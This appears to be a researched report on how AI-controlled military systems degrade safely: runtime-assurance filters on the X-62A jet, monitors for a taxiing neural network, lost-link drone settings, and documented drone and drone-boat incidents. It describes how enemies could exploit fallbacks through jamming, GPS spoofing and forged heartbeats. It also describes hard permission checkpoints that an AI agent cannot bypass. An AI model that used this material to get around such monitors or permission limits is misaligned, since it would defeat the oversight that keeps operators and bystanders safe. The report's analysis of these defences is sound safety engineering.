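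Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He said that every AI test flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The programme included a dogfight between the AI and a human pilot in September 2023. This is good evidence that simple limits can contain an unproven AI, but the final fallback is a safety pilot, who is always on board according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*. A drone has nobody on board and may also have lost contact with its operator.

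A safety trip also ends the manoeuvre, which is fine in a test but costly in combat. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a gentler method on the same aircraft. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. Suppose a forbidden zone lies to the left, the pilot commands a left roll at 40 degrees per second, and the backup commands a right roll at 20. The aircraft rolls left at 25 degrees per second when λ is 0.25, and right at 5 degrees per second when λ is 0.75.

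In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues ran 14 tests of Guardrails over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break four limits: a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the edge of a permitted area and a maximum of 4 g. The paper reports success in all 14 tests. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the permitted area, but it exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the software's model was simpler than the real controls. The model also treated the jet as a single point and ignored the wind.

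The handover had two other weaknesses. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed as λ rose and fell. Near the floor, the software intervened earlier than it needed to. Giving the backup more weight near a limit would reduce the bobbing but give the pilot less control.

The tests are encouraging but few. A system that failed one such test in ten would still pass 14 in a row about 23% of the time. Singletary also heads a company that develops this technology for commercial use. In an earlier test of a similar method, a small quadcopter flying at over 100 kilometres per hour stopped before reaching a virtual fence.

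No AI flew the aircraft in the Guardrails tests. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* cites an earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), which applied a related safety filter to a neural network controller, but only on a simulated X-62A. Flying conditions were also easier than in war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A lacks real-world sensors and has not faced contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. A safety limit depends on accurate measurements of height, speed and position, and an enemy can interfere with the position measurements.

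### A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Cofer, an engineer at the aerospace company Collins, tested runtime assurance on a neural network that estimated from camera images how far an aircraft was from the centre line of the runway or taxiway, so that the controller could steer along it. Small errors matter in this task. For a similar network, Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

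Cofer's team trained the network badly on purpose. They trained one version only on morning images and then had it steer at four in the afternoon, when the light and shadows were different. They trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon.

Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using the network:

- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's movements from satellite data. It was usually the most accurate, so the system preferred it.
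- The vision monitor looked for the painted line with conventional image processing. It took over if GPS was missing or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor added up accelerations from the motion sensors. It was the last resort, because its errors grow with time.

The system chose between three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down is a good example of graceful degradation. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network more time to correct its estimate. Slowing also avoids needless stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard. A separate check on whether the images resembled the training data helped the system decide when to return to the normal command.

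In the runs Cofer presents, the badly trained network would have steered the aircraft off course, but the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft in time. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the monitors miss errors or stop the aircraft needlessly. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing later demonstrated an experimental machine-learning taxi system on a Cessna Caravan, in a project with the European aviation regulator to work out requirements for such AI.

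Cofer questions whether designers can make the monitor and the backup simpler than the AI, since the whole approach depends on this. At an airport they can, because the runway is on a map, the line is painted on the ground and stopping is usually safe. A military truck on a dirt track under GPS jamming would lose the best monitor, have no painted line for the second monitor, and soon drift too far for the third.

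If the monitor has to rely on a neural network, it can at least allow for the network's errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does this for a simulated taxiing aircraft with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. The network outputs a set of combinations that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, rather than a single best guess. The safety filter then allows only actions that are safe for every combination in the set. However, the probability holds only if conditions are like those in the calibration data.

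### When some of the computers fail

Sometimes the AI works properly but a computer running it crashes or loses power. A simple controller can't take over a task such as recognising vehicles in video, so the backup is usually a smaller version of the same AI on another computer. Two papers at MILCOM, a military communications conference, examined how to arrange this for a group of small field computers (nodes) that share the work.

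The traditional backup is an identical copy of each model on another node, but small nodes rarely have enough memory for this. *Failure-Resilient ML Inference at the Edge through Graceful Service Degradation* (Hanafy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of backup that need fewer resources: a smaller, less accurate model, a slower service, or a service that processes fewer frames per second. A slower service might run on a more distant node, or use only the processing time that more urgent tasks leave free.

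Smaller models can use much less memory with little loss of accuracy. Hanafy and colleagues cite a compressed version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that needs about an eighth of the memory and loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A compressed object detector saved even more memory but lost 2.4 points on a standard detection score. Both losses were measured on public collections of everyday photographs, so they could be larger on smoky or blurred images.

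The 2023 paper tested the idea in a simulation of ten Jetson Nano computers, small boards that suit robots and cameras. Each application needed a main model and a backup on another computer. When the backups were full copies of the main models, the system could protect only ten applications before worst-case accuracy fell rapidly. With smaller backups, it could support up to 17 with almost no drop. Beyond 19, even the main models no longer fitted.

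Lower frame rates reduce the load on the surviving node. Suppose it can process 40 frames per second and already handles one camera at 24. A second camera at 24 would bring the total to 48, and unprocessed frames would pile up. If the second camera ran at 10, the total would be 34 and the node could keep up. Hanafy and colleagues calculated a similar case, in which a backup fitted only after its rate fell from 24 frames per second to 10. Combining a smaller model with a lower rate preserved most of the original frame rate.

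The lower frame rate matters more for faster targets. A truck at 15 metres per second moves 0.6 metres between frames at 24 frames per second and 1.5 metres at 10, which is unlikely to cause problems for a tracker. A missile at 250 metres per second moves about 10 metres between frames at the higher rate and 25 metres at the lower. Reduced accuracy can also be dangerous, and Hanafy and colleagues warn that it could be life-threatening in a self-driving car. An operator who doesn't know that a smaller model has taken over may trust it as much as the original.

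Many of the same researchers wrote the second paper, *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge* (Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025), with colleagues from the US Army Research Laboratory. They built two test networks, one with five servers on fast cables and another with five Jetson Orin computers on Wi-Fi to represent a battlefield. Data took about 36 times as long to cross the Wi-Fi network, and the models ran about five times slower.

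On the battlefield network, switching to a backup that was already in memory took an average of 3 milliseconds, but detecting the failure took 1.5 seconds. The nodes sent a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds, but the timeout had to be much longer because the Wi-Fi was unreliable. A drone at 20 metres per second would fly 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, half of the 60-metre margin in the stopping-distance example.

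A backup on disk takes longer to start because the computer has to load it first. On the battlefield network this took 0.17 seconds on average and up to half a second. *FailLite* (2025), an earlier design from the same group, therefore keeps backups in memory for critical applications and on disk for the rest.

The backup also competes with whatever was already running on the surviving node. With a full-size backup, the displaced application's processing time rose by 17%, and that of the other application on the node rose by 10%. With a smaller model as the backup, the displaced application ran 12% faster than before the failure, but the other application still slowed by 8%.

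Gudipaty and colleagues also tried an ensemble, a group of small models on different nodes that can each work alone but give a better answer together. *MEL* (2025), which describes the design, reports that an ensemble 40% of the size of the original model performed about as well and kept 95.6% of its accuracy after failures. But on the battlefield network, detecting a failure took about six seconds, during which the drone would fly 120 metres.

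These experiments tested crashed nodes but not enemy jamming. Jamming could make healthy nodes look dead, and each false alarm would move more work onto the nodes that remained in contact. Gudipaty and colleagues warn that recovery can cause further failures in this way. They also point out that most designs depend on a single controller to detect failures and assign backups, and that the controller can fail too.

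### What a boundary cannot express

Runtime assurance works only if designers can turn a danger into a number the vehicle can measure. Hobbs and colleagues write each safety rule as an inequality. For example, if two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, the distance between them minus 30 must never fall below zero. "Do not hit the ground" becomes a minimum height above the terrain. The F-16 can measure its height, the terrain does not move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

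Designers cannot write "this is a lawful target" this way. Whether a target is lawful depends on who the people are, what they are doing, whether they are trying to surrender, and whether the harm to civilians nearby would be excessive for the military advantage. No sensor measures any of these. A second classifier added to check the first would be another neural network with errors of its own. In this case, the answer to Cofer's question is no, because a monitor that could recognise lawful targets would be at least as complex as the AI it supervised.

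Designers can still limit the circumstances of an attack. A drone's software could allow an attack only if the target is within 200 metres of coordinates that a human approved, the approval is less than ten minutes old, and the point of impact is outside every protected site on a stored list. A computer can check all three rules, and they would prevent many mistakes. But an attack on an ambulance that drove into the 200-metre circle in the ninth minute would also satisfy them. A spoofed satellite signal could also make the drone put the circle in the wrong place.

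The backup also needs time to abort. The drone in the earlier example flies at 20 metres per second and needs 60 metres to stop, so the order to abort must come at least three seconds before impact. If the people at the target raise their hands two seconds before impact, even a perfect monitor could not stop the drone in time.

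## What should an uncrewed vehicle do when it loses its link?

A simple backup controller can keep a drone level and clear of the ground, but someone has to decide beforehand where the drone should go if it loses its link. Losing contact with an uncrewed aircraft is routine, and operators nearly always regain control soon afterwards, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The decision therefore matters mainly when contact does not come back, or when an enemy has cut the link to trigger the fallback.

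### The usual choices

Each of the common behaviours depends on something that may have failed along with the link.

| Behaviour | What it needs | Main risk in war |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter (circle or hover) | Fuel, and a known position to avoid drifting | Uses up the battery in view of the enemy |
| Return | A known position, a clear route and enough fuel | Can lead the enemy to the launch site |
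| Land | Suitable ground underneath | Capture |
| Stop (boats and ground vehicles) | Brakes, or calm water | Becomes an obstacle or an easy target |
| Continue the route | A known position and orders that are still valid | Nobody can call the vehicle back |
| Destroy itself | A trigger that still works | A false alarm costs the whole vehicle |

Aircraft that lose their link typically return toward base, because there they come within range of a direct radio link. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, tested whether a drone's response to losing its link disturbs other air traffic. Twelve retired controllers handled busy simulated traffic near Los Angeles that included one drone. In different runs, the drone lost its link and turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its planned route. None of the three responses made a statistically significant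 difference to the controllers' workload or to how often aircraft came too close together. The early turn averaged the most such events, 0.83 against 0.60 overall, and a study with 12 controllers could easily miss a real difference of that size.

Some military drones continue their planned mission by default when they lose contact. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the manual for a tactical drone, explains that the aircraft does this because crews expect to lose contact when they fly with its "stealth switch" on. The manual adds that many local laws require the drone to return instead. It also warns that if the link drops while the drone is paused in mid-flight with the fallback disabled, the drone stays where it is until the link comes back or the battery runs low.

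For a small drone, self-destruction usually means a deliberate crash. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes options written for a drone competition whose rules put the safety of the surrounding airspace above saving the aircraft. The autopilot moves every control surface to its limit and cuts the throttle so the aircraft spins into the ground, and nobody can reverse this once it begins. The software crashes the aircraft only if the operator has set one parameter to 42. With most other values, it only sends a message that it would have ended the flight, so operators can test the settings safely.

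Precautions of this kind matter because keys can be pressed by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays a 2011 Pentagon test report in which the wire of an operator's headset pressed the space bar and started the self-destruct sequence of a Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone. A self-destruct system can also fail when the operator needs it. PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* warns that its version runs on the autopilot, so it will not trigger if the autopilot crashes completely or loses power. ArduPilot's version uses a second processor that ends the flight if the main one stops communicating.

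### How an operator sets the fallback

ArduPilot is a good example of how the choice works in practice because it publishes all its options. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists the settings for multirotor drones that lose contact with the ground station. The default timeout is five seconds.

| Setting | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Returns to the launch point |
| 3 | Retraces its route, or returns directly if it can't |
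| 4 | Retraces its route, or lands if it can't |
| 5 | Lands |
| 6 | Flies a landing sequence from its mission plan, or returns if there is none |
| 7 | Brakes, or lands if its software has no brake mode |

The chosen action comes late in a series of checks:

1. If no ground station has ever connected, the fallback stays off.
2. If the drone is already on the ground with its motors armed, it switches them off.
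3. If the operator has allowed exceptions, the drone may finish a landing, continue a programmed mission, or stay under the control of a pilot with a separate radio.
4. Otherwise it carries out the chosen action.
5. If that action is a return and the drone has no usable satellite position, it lands instead.

The last step matters most in war, where an enemy may jam both the link and satellite navigation. A drone set to Return will then land wherever it is. When the link comes back, the drone stays in its fallback mode until the operator switches it to another.

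The menu also leaves room for human error. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* describes a separate menu for losing the pilot's hand controller, and its numbers do not match those in the first. In the first menu, setting 3 makes the drone retrace its route, and an invalid number, such as 99, makes it return home. In the second, both make it land. An operator who copied settings from the first menu to the second could land a drone among enemy troops when it should have come home.

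Aeroplanes cannot hover, so their fallback has two stages. In ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, an aircraft that briefly loses the pilot's radio signal circles by default, since turning may help its antenna pick up the signal again. If the signal returns during this stage, the aircraft resumes what it was doing. If the loss lasts longer, it heads home and keeps going even if the signal returns. An operator can exempt programmed missions from both stages.

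The competition software allows much more detailed instructions, because the operator can write a separate script for each kind of failure. One script might tell the aircraft to circle for a minute and then fly home by a set route at a different altitude. If the link returns, the aircraft normally resumes its mission where it left off.

ArduPilot's *Failsafes* lists options for ground vehicles and boats to do nothing, return home, hold, or retrace their route home. A boat that doesn't know its position cannot return home or retrace its route. If it stops its engine, it will drift with the wind and current.

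Several fallbacks may also trigger at once. The PX4 autopilot ranks its actions by severity, and the more severe one wins. From mildest to most severe, the order is:

- a warning
- hold
- return
- land
- stop the motors
- end the flight

In one PX4 example, a drone returns if it loses the pilot's controller and lands if it loses the ground station. If it loses both, it lands. Ranking landing above returning suits civilian flying, where a drone with several faults should come down before it hurts someone. Over enemy territory, returning can be the better choice, because a drone that lands there is probably lost, while one that heads home may survive.

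### Fire Scout, 2010

On 2 August 2010, an uncrewed Fire Scout helicopter lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base, according to FlightGlobal (2010). Instead, it flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. It was still about 40 miles from the city, a Navy spokesman told CBS News (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*). The operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter at a Navy airfield.

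The helicopter had detected the loss of its link, because its transponder was sending air traffic controllers the code for lost communications, but its return failed. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", restricted Fire Scout flights and wrote a correction. According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its return, and cancelled the return.

If that is right, the weakness is general. Suppose the software starts a fallback only when the link drops. A last command that arrives at that moment can cancel the fallback, and nothing restarts it because the link is already down and cannot drop again. The aircraft then has neither an operator nor a fallback. A safer design checks continuously whether the link is working, so that a cancelled fallback starts again a few seconds later.

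The Register also mentions an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed US drone, that failed to follow its lost-link procedure over Afghanistan. Its operators could not regain control, and a US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

### Drone boats off California, 2025

No public report attributes any of three 2025 accidents with US Navy drone boats to a lost link, although they look like further cases of failed fallbacks.

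In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. According to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them dead in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the article, puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen.

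In a follow-up report that the newspaper saw, four sailors complained of safety violations and misguidance by the company. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied publicly that engineers had fixed a software fault before testing resumed, and that such events are the right place to find problems between systems built on different assumptions.

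Anduril has a point about tests, but in a war an enemy would have had all night to attack the idle boats. Idling is a reasonable fallback for one boat, but much less so for a dozen at once. Boats that run the same software with the same settings are likely to stop together, so having many of them gives little protection against a shared fault.

On 23 June, a drone boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor and threw the captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy stopped the exercise for a safety review and did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a malfunction was responsible.

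Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, attributes the accident to human error. Crews were supposed to leave L3Harris's autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock, and the software switched on. It required the drone boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, but the tow rope was shorter than that. The drone sped off, still tied to the towboat, and swerved back and forth in front of it until the towboat capsized. For reasons that remain unclear, the drone then turned back and sped towards the overturned boat. The captain of another towboat steered between them, and a third boat rescued the person in the water.

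L3Harris said that the operator did not work for the company. The boats later got a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. These changes are sensible because the captain of the towboat had no way to take control. A stop switch within reach would have helped more than any lost-link procedure, since the link was working well enough to deliver the wrong command.

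In July, a boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix its software, a second boat hit it at speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision and reported that Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) judged from the pictures that the stalled boat was Saronic's and the other BlackSea's.

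A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and a Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

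| Incident | Link lost? | What the fallback did | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Scout, August 2010 | Yes | Failed to bring the helicopter back | Fallback software |
| Idled boats, May 2025 | Not reported | Stopped the boats where they were in the way | Software that rejected commands |
| Towed boat, June 2025 | No | Did not start | A mistaken command, and no way to stop the boat from the towboat |
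| Collision, July 2025 | Not reported | Unknown, as nobody has published why the first boat stalled | Unpublished |

Only the Fire Scout incident is a clear failure of a lost-link fallback. With the idled boats, the fallback probably did what its designers intended but still caused a hazard. Better lost-link procedures would not have prevented the June accident, and too little information is public to tell whether they would have prevented the collision.

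### Can an enemy trigger the fallback on purpose?

None of these accidents involved an enemy. In war, an enemy who knows what a drone does when it loses its link can trigger that behavior by jamming the link. A predictable fallback may therefore give the enemy an easy way to control the drone.

How much a lost link disrupts a mission depends on how the vehicle responds. Suppose a drone is flying towards its target when a jammer blocks its link for one minute. If it hovers, it loses one minute of flying time. If it turns for home, it loses two, because it has to fly the same distance back. At that rate, five minutes of jamming would use up a third of a 30-minute battery. If the drone lands, the mission is over. If it continues its route, it loses no time.

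Returning can also reveal where the operators are. A drone that flies straight back to its launch point shows the enemy the direction of that point. If the enemy jams two drones from the same site in different places, their paths home cross at the site. A one-degree error in measuring a path would put the estimate off by about 175 metres at ten kilometres, close enough to send another drone to search. Retracing the outward route makes the site harder to locate, though the route still ends there.

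Self-destruction is the most dangerous fallback to let an enemy trigger. ArduPilot has an optional setting that crashes the aircraft immediately if it loses its ground station link and satellite navigation at the same time. In a competition, this protects the public from an aircraft that may not know where it is. In war, it would let anyone with a strong enough jammer bring the aircraft down. The same software crashes an aircraft that leaves its permitted area, so an enemy could also try to send false satellite signals that make it appear to be outside that area. An operator can limit how many times the aircraft may lose its link and still resume its mission, but an enemy could reach that limit with a few bursts of jamming at least 30 seconds apart.

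False signals can also stop a fallback from starting. If an attacker blocks the operator's commands but sends forged heartbeats, the drone may behave as if it were still under control. Digital signatures would let the drone reject forged heartbeats and orders, but they don't help against jamming.

The most famous possible example is the RQ-170, a secret US stealth drone that Iran captured in December 2011 and displayed largely intact. Iran said its forces brought the drone down electronically, while US officials blamed a malfunction. In the best-known version of Iran's account, the attackers jammed the link so that the drone would head home, then sent false satellite signals so that it would land in the wrong place.

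The second step is simple in principle. If false signals shift a drone's reported position 100 kilometres east, its navigation system will show that it has reached home when it is 100 kilometres to the west. This is much harder in practice because military receivers can use encrypted signals that are difficult to imitate. Neither government has published evidence that would settle the matter. Fern and colleagues list the RQ-170 with the Fire Scout as aircraft that did not follow their lost-link procedures as the crew expected, which is compatible with either explanation. The RQ-170 case is therefore weak evidence that anyone has carried out this attack, but the attack is plausible enough for designers to plan against it.

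### Making a fallback harder to exploit

One defence is to require several independent triggers. A drone might have two radio links on different frequencies and start its fallback only when both are silent. If an enemy can block each link independently 30% of the time, both will be silent 9% of the time. If one jammer covers both frequencies, the figure is still 30%. The triggers help only if the enemy needs different equipment, or a different position, to set off each one.

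Battery life is a trigger that a jammer cannot easily fake. PX4 can compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to fly home, and turn the drone back when the two are equal. An operator could switch off the lost-link trigger and rely on this one, so that the drone keeps working through the jamming until it has to leave. However, PX4 needs the drone's position to calculate the time home. According to its manual, without a position estimate this trigger never starts a return, and the operator gets no warning. An enemy could therefore disable the trigger by jamming satellite navigation for long enough. A lower battery limit that does not depend on distance would still work, but by then the drone may be too far away to get home.

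A drone can also take a milder action first. PX4 lets operators put a second boundary inside the outer one, so that a drone might hold at the inner boundary and end its flight only if it still crosses the outer. The gap between the boundaries has to exceed the drone's braking distance plus an allowance for wind and position error. Holding first gives the operator a chance to spot false signals before the drone destroys itself, but only if the link is still working.

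Another defence is to vary what the drone does when it loses its link. If planners prepare five routes home and choose one at random before each flight, an ambush on one of them will catch the drone about one time in five. ArduPilot's scripts already allow a different plan for every flight. Planners would also have to vary the landing site, or the enemy could wait there.

Variation also makes it harder for friendly air defence crews to recognise a returning drone, which is easier if the drone behaves predictably, as the Department of Defense's 2007 guide required. Drones can be predictable to their own side but not to the enemy if planners share the day's plan only with friendly forces. The controllers in Fern and colleagues' experiment coped with several procedures, but each handled only one drone at a time, and nobody was jamming their radios. The plan can also leak, and any drone that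 the enemy captures in working order may have it in memory.

The most promising defence is to apply the fallback to separate functions instead of the whole vehicle. PX4 does this in a small way when a manually flown multirotor drone loses its position estimate. It stops holding the drone in place but keeps controlling its height, which doesn't require a position, and leaves the steering to the pilot. PX4 also lets an operator choose the flight modes in which the drone ignores a lost link, so the same drone can return if a pilot was steering it but carry on if it was following a programmed route.

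A reconnaissance drone could do much more without its link. It could switch off its transmitter, whose signal might reveal its position to the enemy, and record video instead of sending it. It would then finish its route and hand over the video when it landed, so jamming would only delay the video's delivery.

This works less well for an attack drone. If it keeps flying but locks its weapon until the link returns, it is safer for bystanders, and its operators may get it back. But the enemy can then prevent the attack for as long as the jamming lasts, so some forces let their drones strike without a link.

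## How does a command post carry on without its AI?

A command post is the headquarters from which a commander and staff direct a unit in the field. Its AI may summarise intelligence reports, plan deliveries of fuel and ammunition, help medics interpret scans, or draft orders. No aircraft crashes when this AI stops, so the staff usually has longer to react than a drone's autopilot does. But the unit still needs fuel and the wounded still need treatment, so someone must decide which tasks can wait for the link to return and which people must take over.

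When a command post loses its network link, it also loses any AI hosted in a distant data centre. AI on a computer in the command post keeps answering from stored data that is no longer being updated, so the staff may not notice the problem at first. *Edge-Enabled Multimodal Clinical Workflows Under DIL Operational Constraints* (Killcommons) describes a medical system that runs locally and hides the state of the network, so that clinicians work the same way with or without a connection. This spares busy medics a distraction, but they may also need to know that a patient's record is six hours old.

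### Which tasks can wait?

A staff might sort its tasks like this:

| Task | Can it wait? | Can people do it by hand? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly forecast of spare parts | Yes | Yes, slowly | Wait for the link |
| Copying medical records to a hospital at home | Yes | Only in part | Queue the records |
| Daily intelligence summary | For a few hours | Yes, in a shorter form | Write it by hand |
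| Tonight's fuel deliveries | No | Yes | Plan from the last count |
| Reading a casualty's scan where there is no radiologist | No | No | Use a local model, or move the patient |
| Searching hundreds of video feeds during an attack | No | No | Use a local model, or watch fewer feeds |

When people take over the AI's work, they usually get less of it done. Suppose 600 reports arrive each hour and the AI reads them all. Five analysts who each read one a minute can read only 300 an hour, so after four hours they have 1,200 unread reports. The staff therefore needs to decide in advance which reports to read first, such as those about enemy units within a day's march.

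When a command post loses its AI, how hard a task is to take back depends on the staff's expertise as well as the amount of work. In an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, AI was most useful for text-heavy planning tasks and for filling gaps in the staff's expertise. People still had to check the graphics and the realism of the plans, and make the final judgement. Without the AI, any officer can still read and summarise a document, though more slowly. But if the AI was doing an engineer's work on a staff that never had an engineer, nobody there can take over that work.

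People may also do the work less well than the AI. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a time-pressured US Air Force experiment in which AI tools did better than human planners, although none of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. As such tools improve, a staff's performance will drop more when it loses them.

The usual solution for tasks that can't be delayed or handed to people is a smaller model on a local computer. Killcommons, who heads the company ZuluCare, proposes this for combat medicine, where first-aid posts often have no connection and forward surgical teams have an unreliable one. The local computer analyses scans, writes reports and queues less urgent uploads. Killcommons says these functions kept working without the network in pilot observations, but has not yet published measurements.

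### Queuing an action until the link returns

Deferral can be dangerous if the system sends everything in the queue when the link comes back. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a vehicle, and the link drops before the order reaches the launcher. At 30 kilometres per hour, the vehicle would travel 500 metres for every minute the order is delayed.

| Delay | Farthest the vehicle can be | Area it could be in |
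|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | 200 m | 0.13 km² |
| 1 minute | 500 m | 0.8 km² |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km² |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² |

After ten minutes, the target information in the approval is out of date. A weapon sent to the old coordinates may hit an empty field or people who have arrived there since.

The longest safe delay is the distance the target can move before the approval no longer applies, divided by the target's top speed. If an officer approves an attack only within 200 metres of a point, and the target is a vehicle that can reach 30 km/h, the limit is 24 seconds. If the weapon takes 15 seconds to arrive, the order can wait in the queue for only nine. The calculation should use the vehicle's top speed even if it was parked when the officer saw it.

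A safe queue needs four steps:

1. **Store the action with its reasons.** The record includes who approved it, the target's position, the time of the image and the rules in force.
2. **Add a time stamp and an expiry time.** These travel with the order, so the receiver can reject an old order even if a cancellation never reaches it.
3. **Recheck on reconnection.** The system deletes expired actions and compares the stored reasons with current information. If anything important has changed, the action goes back to the officer.
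4. **Run the action only once.** Each action has a unique number, and the receiver keeps a list of the numbers it has already carried out.

The last step deals with a common problem on bad links. Suppose a command post orders 5,000 litres of fuel, gets no reply, and can't tell whether the order or the reply was lost. If it sends the order again, the depot may dispatch two trucks, but if it doesn't, the depot may dispatch none. When the order has a unique number, the command post can safely repeat it until it gets an answer, because the depot recognises the second copy and only repeats its reply. The depot can delete the number from its list once the order has expired, since it would reject any later copy anyway.

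People can accidentally defeat this protection. If an officer gets tired of waiting and orders the fuel by voice radio, the queued order will still go out when the data link returns. The officer needs to read out the order's number, and the depot has to enter it in the same list.

A queue also needs an order of priority, because the link may return only briefly. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026), a design for sensors and drones that spend long periods out of contact, assumes a slow radio link of 9.6 kilobits per second. A report with a full digital signature is 3,428 bytes, while a routine one is 91. In two minutes, the link can carry at most 42 signed reports or about 1,580 routine ones. Cancellations and new sightings should go first, because they determine whether the older orders are still worth sending.

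Expiry times depend on an accurate clock. Many military systems take the time from navigation satellites, so an attacker who spoofs the signal could set the clock back and make an expired approval valid again. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* proposes comparing clocks with nearby devices and using a hardware counter that can only go up. If the clock shows a time before the mission began, the device stops acting autonomously. This check also catches accidental faults, such as a dead battery that resets the clock to 1970.

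Some conflicts remain even if every queue works perfectly. Two command posts that cannot talk to each other may both assign the last fuel truck. Software can settle the conflicting records by a fixed rule, such as "the earlier order wins", but the truck can still go to only one place at a time. The staff can prevent this conflict by dividing the trucks beforehand, so that each post assigns only its own share. However, one post may then run out while the other has idle trucks.

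### What may an agent do while cut off?

A language-model agent can use other software as well as answer questions. It might order spare parts, change a delivery schedule or send messages to other units. If its information is old, it could send fuel trucks to a village that the enemy captured an hour ago.

One remedy is to reduce the agent's permissions in steps. A supply agent might have three levels, with the worse of the two conditions deciding which applies:

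| Link | Age of stock data | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Under 1 hour | Act | Orders up to 5,000 litres of fuel and informs the staff |
| Intermittent | 1 to 6 hours | Draft | Prepares an order for an officer to check and send |
| Down | Over 6 hours | Read | Answers questions from stored data and states its age |

The agent must not be able to change its own level. Telling it in the prompt not to order fuel while offline is a weak safeguard, because the model may misread or fail to follow the instruction. A stronger design puts the passwords and signing keys in a separate program that checks every action. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* recommends this kind of checkpoint, on separate hardware if possible, so that the AI cannot bypass it.

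The same design has the most detailed public schedule for reducing permissions, which it calls "authority decay". It is written for sensors and drones, but the principle is the same:

| Time without contact | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Everything approved before the mission |
| 24 to 48 hours | Sense, classify and report, but not recommend attacks |
| 48 to 72 hours | Sense passively and report its own status |
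| Over 72 hours | Protect itself and transmit a beacon |

The thresholds are adjustable, and 24 hours is far too long for any decision about a moving target, since the vehicle in the earlier example could be 720 kilometres away by then. The design partly accounts for this, because an attack needs a commander's approval, which has its own time limit. Time without contact is a crude measure of risk, because a system with a perfect link can still have bad data. Nobody has built the design, and its performance figures are estimates.

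An enemy could also exploit the schedule by jamming the system for three days, which would reduce it to a beacon, much as jamming can send a drone home. But an agent that keeps its full permissions when cut off may act on information that the enemy knows is out of date. For supply orders, limiting the agent to writing drafts is a reasonable compromise, because the work continues and an officer has to look at each order.

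However, drafts can also mislead people. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for an initial plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took 30 minutes to realise this. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

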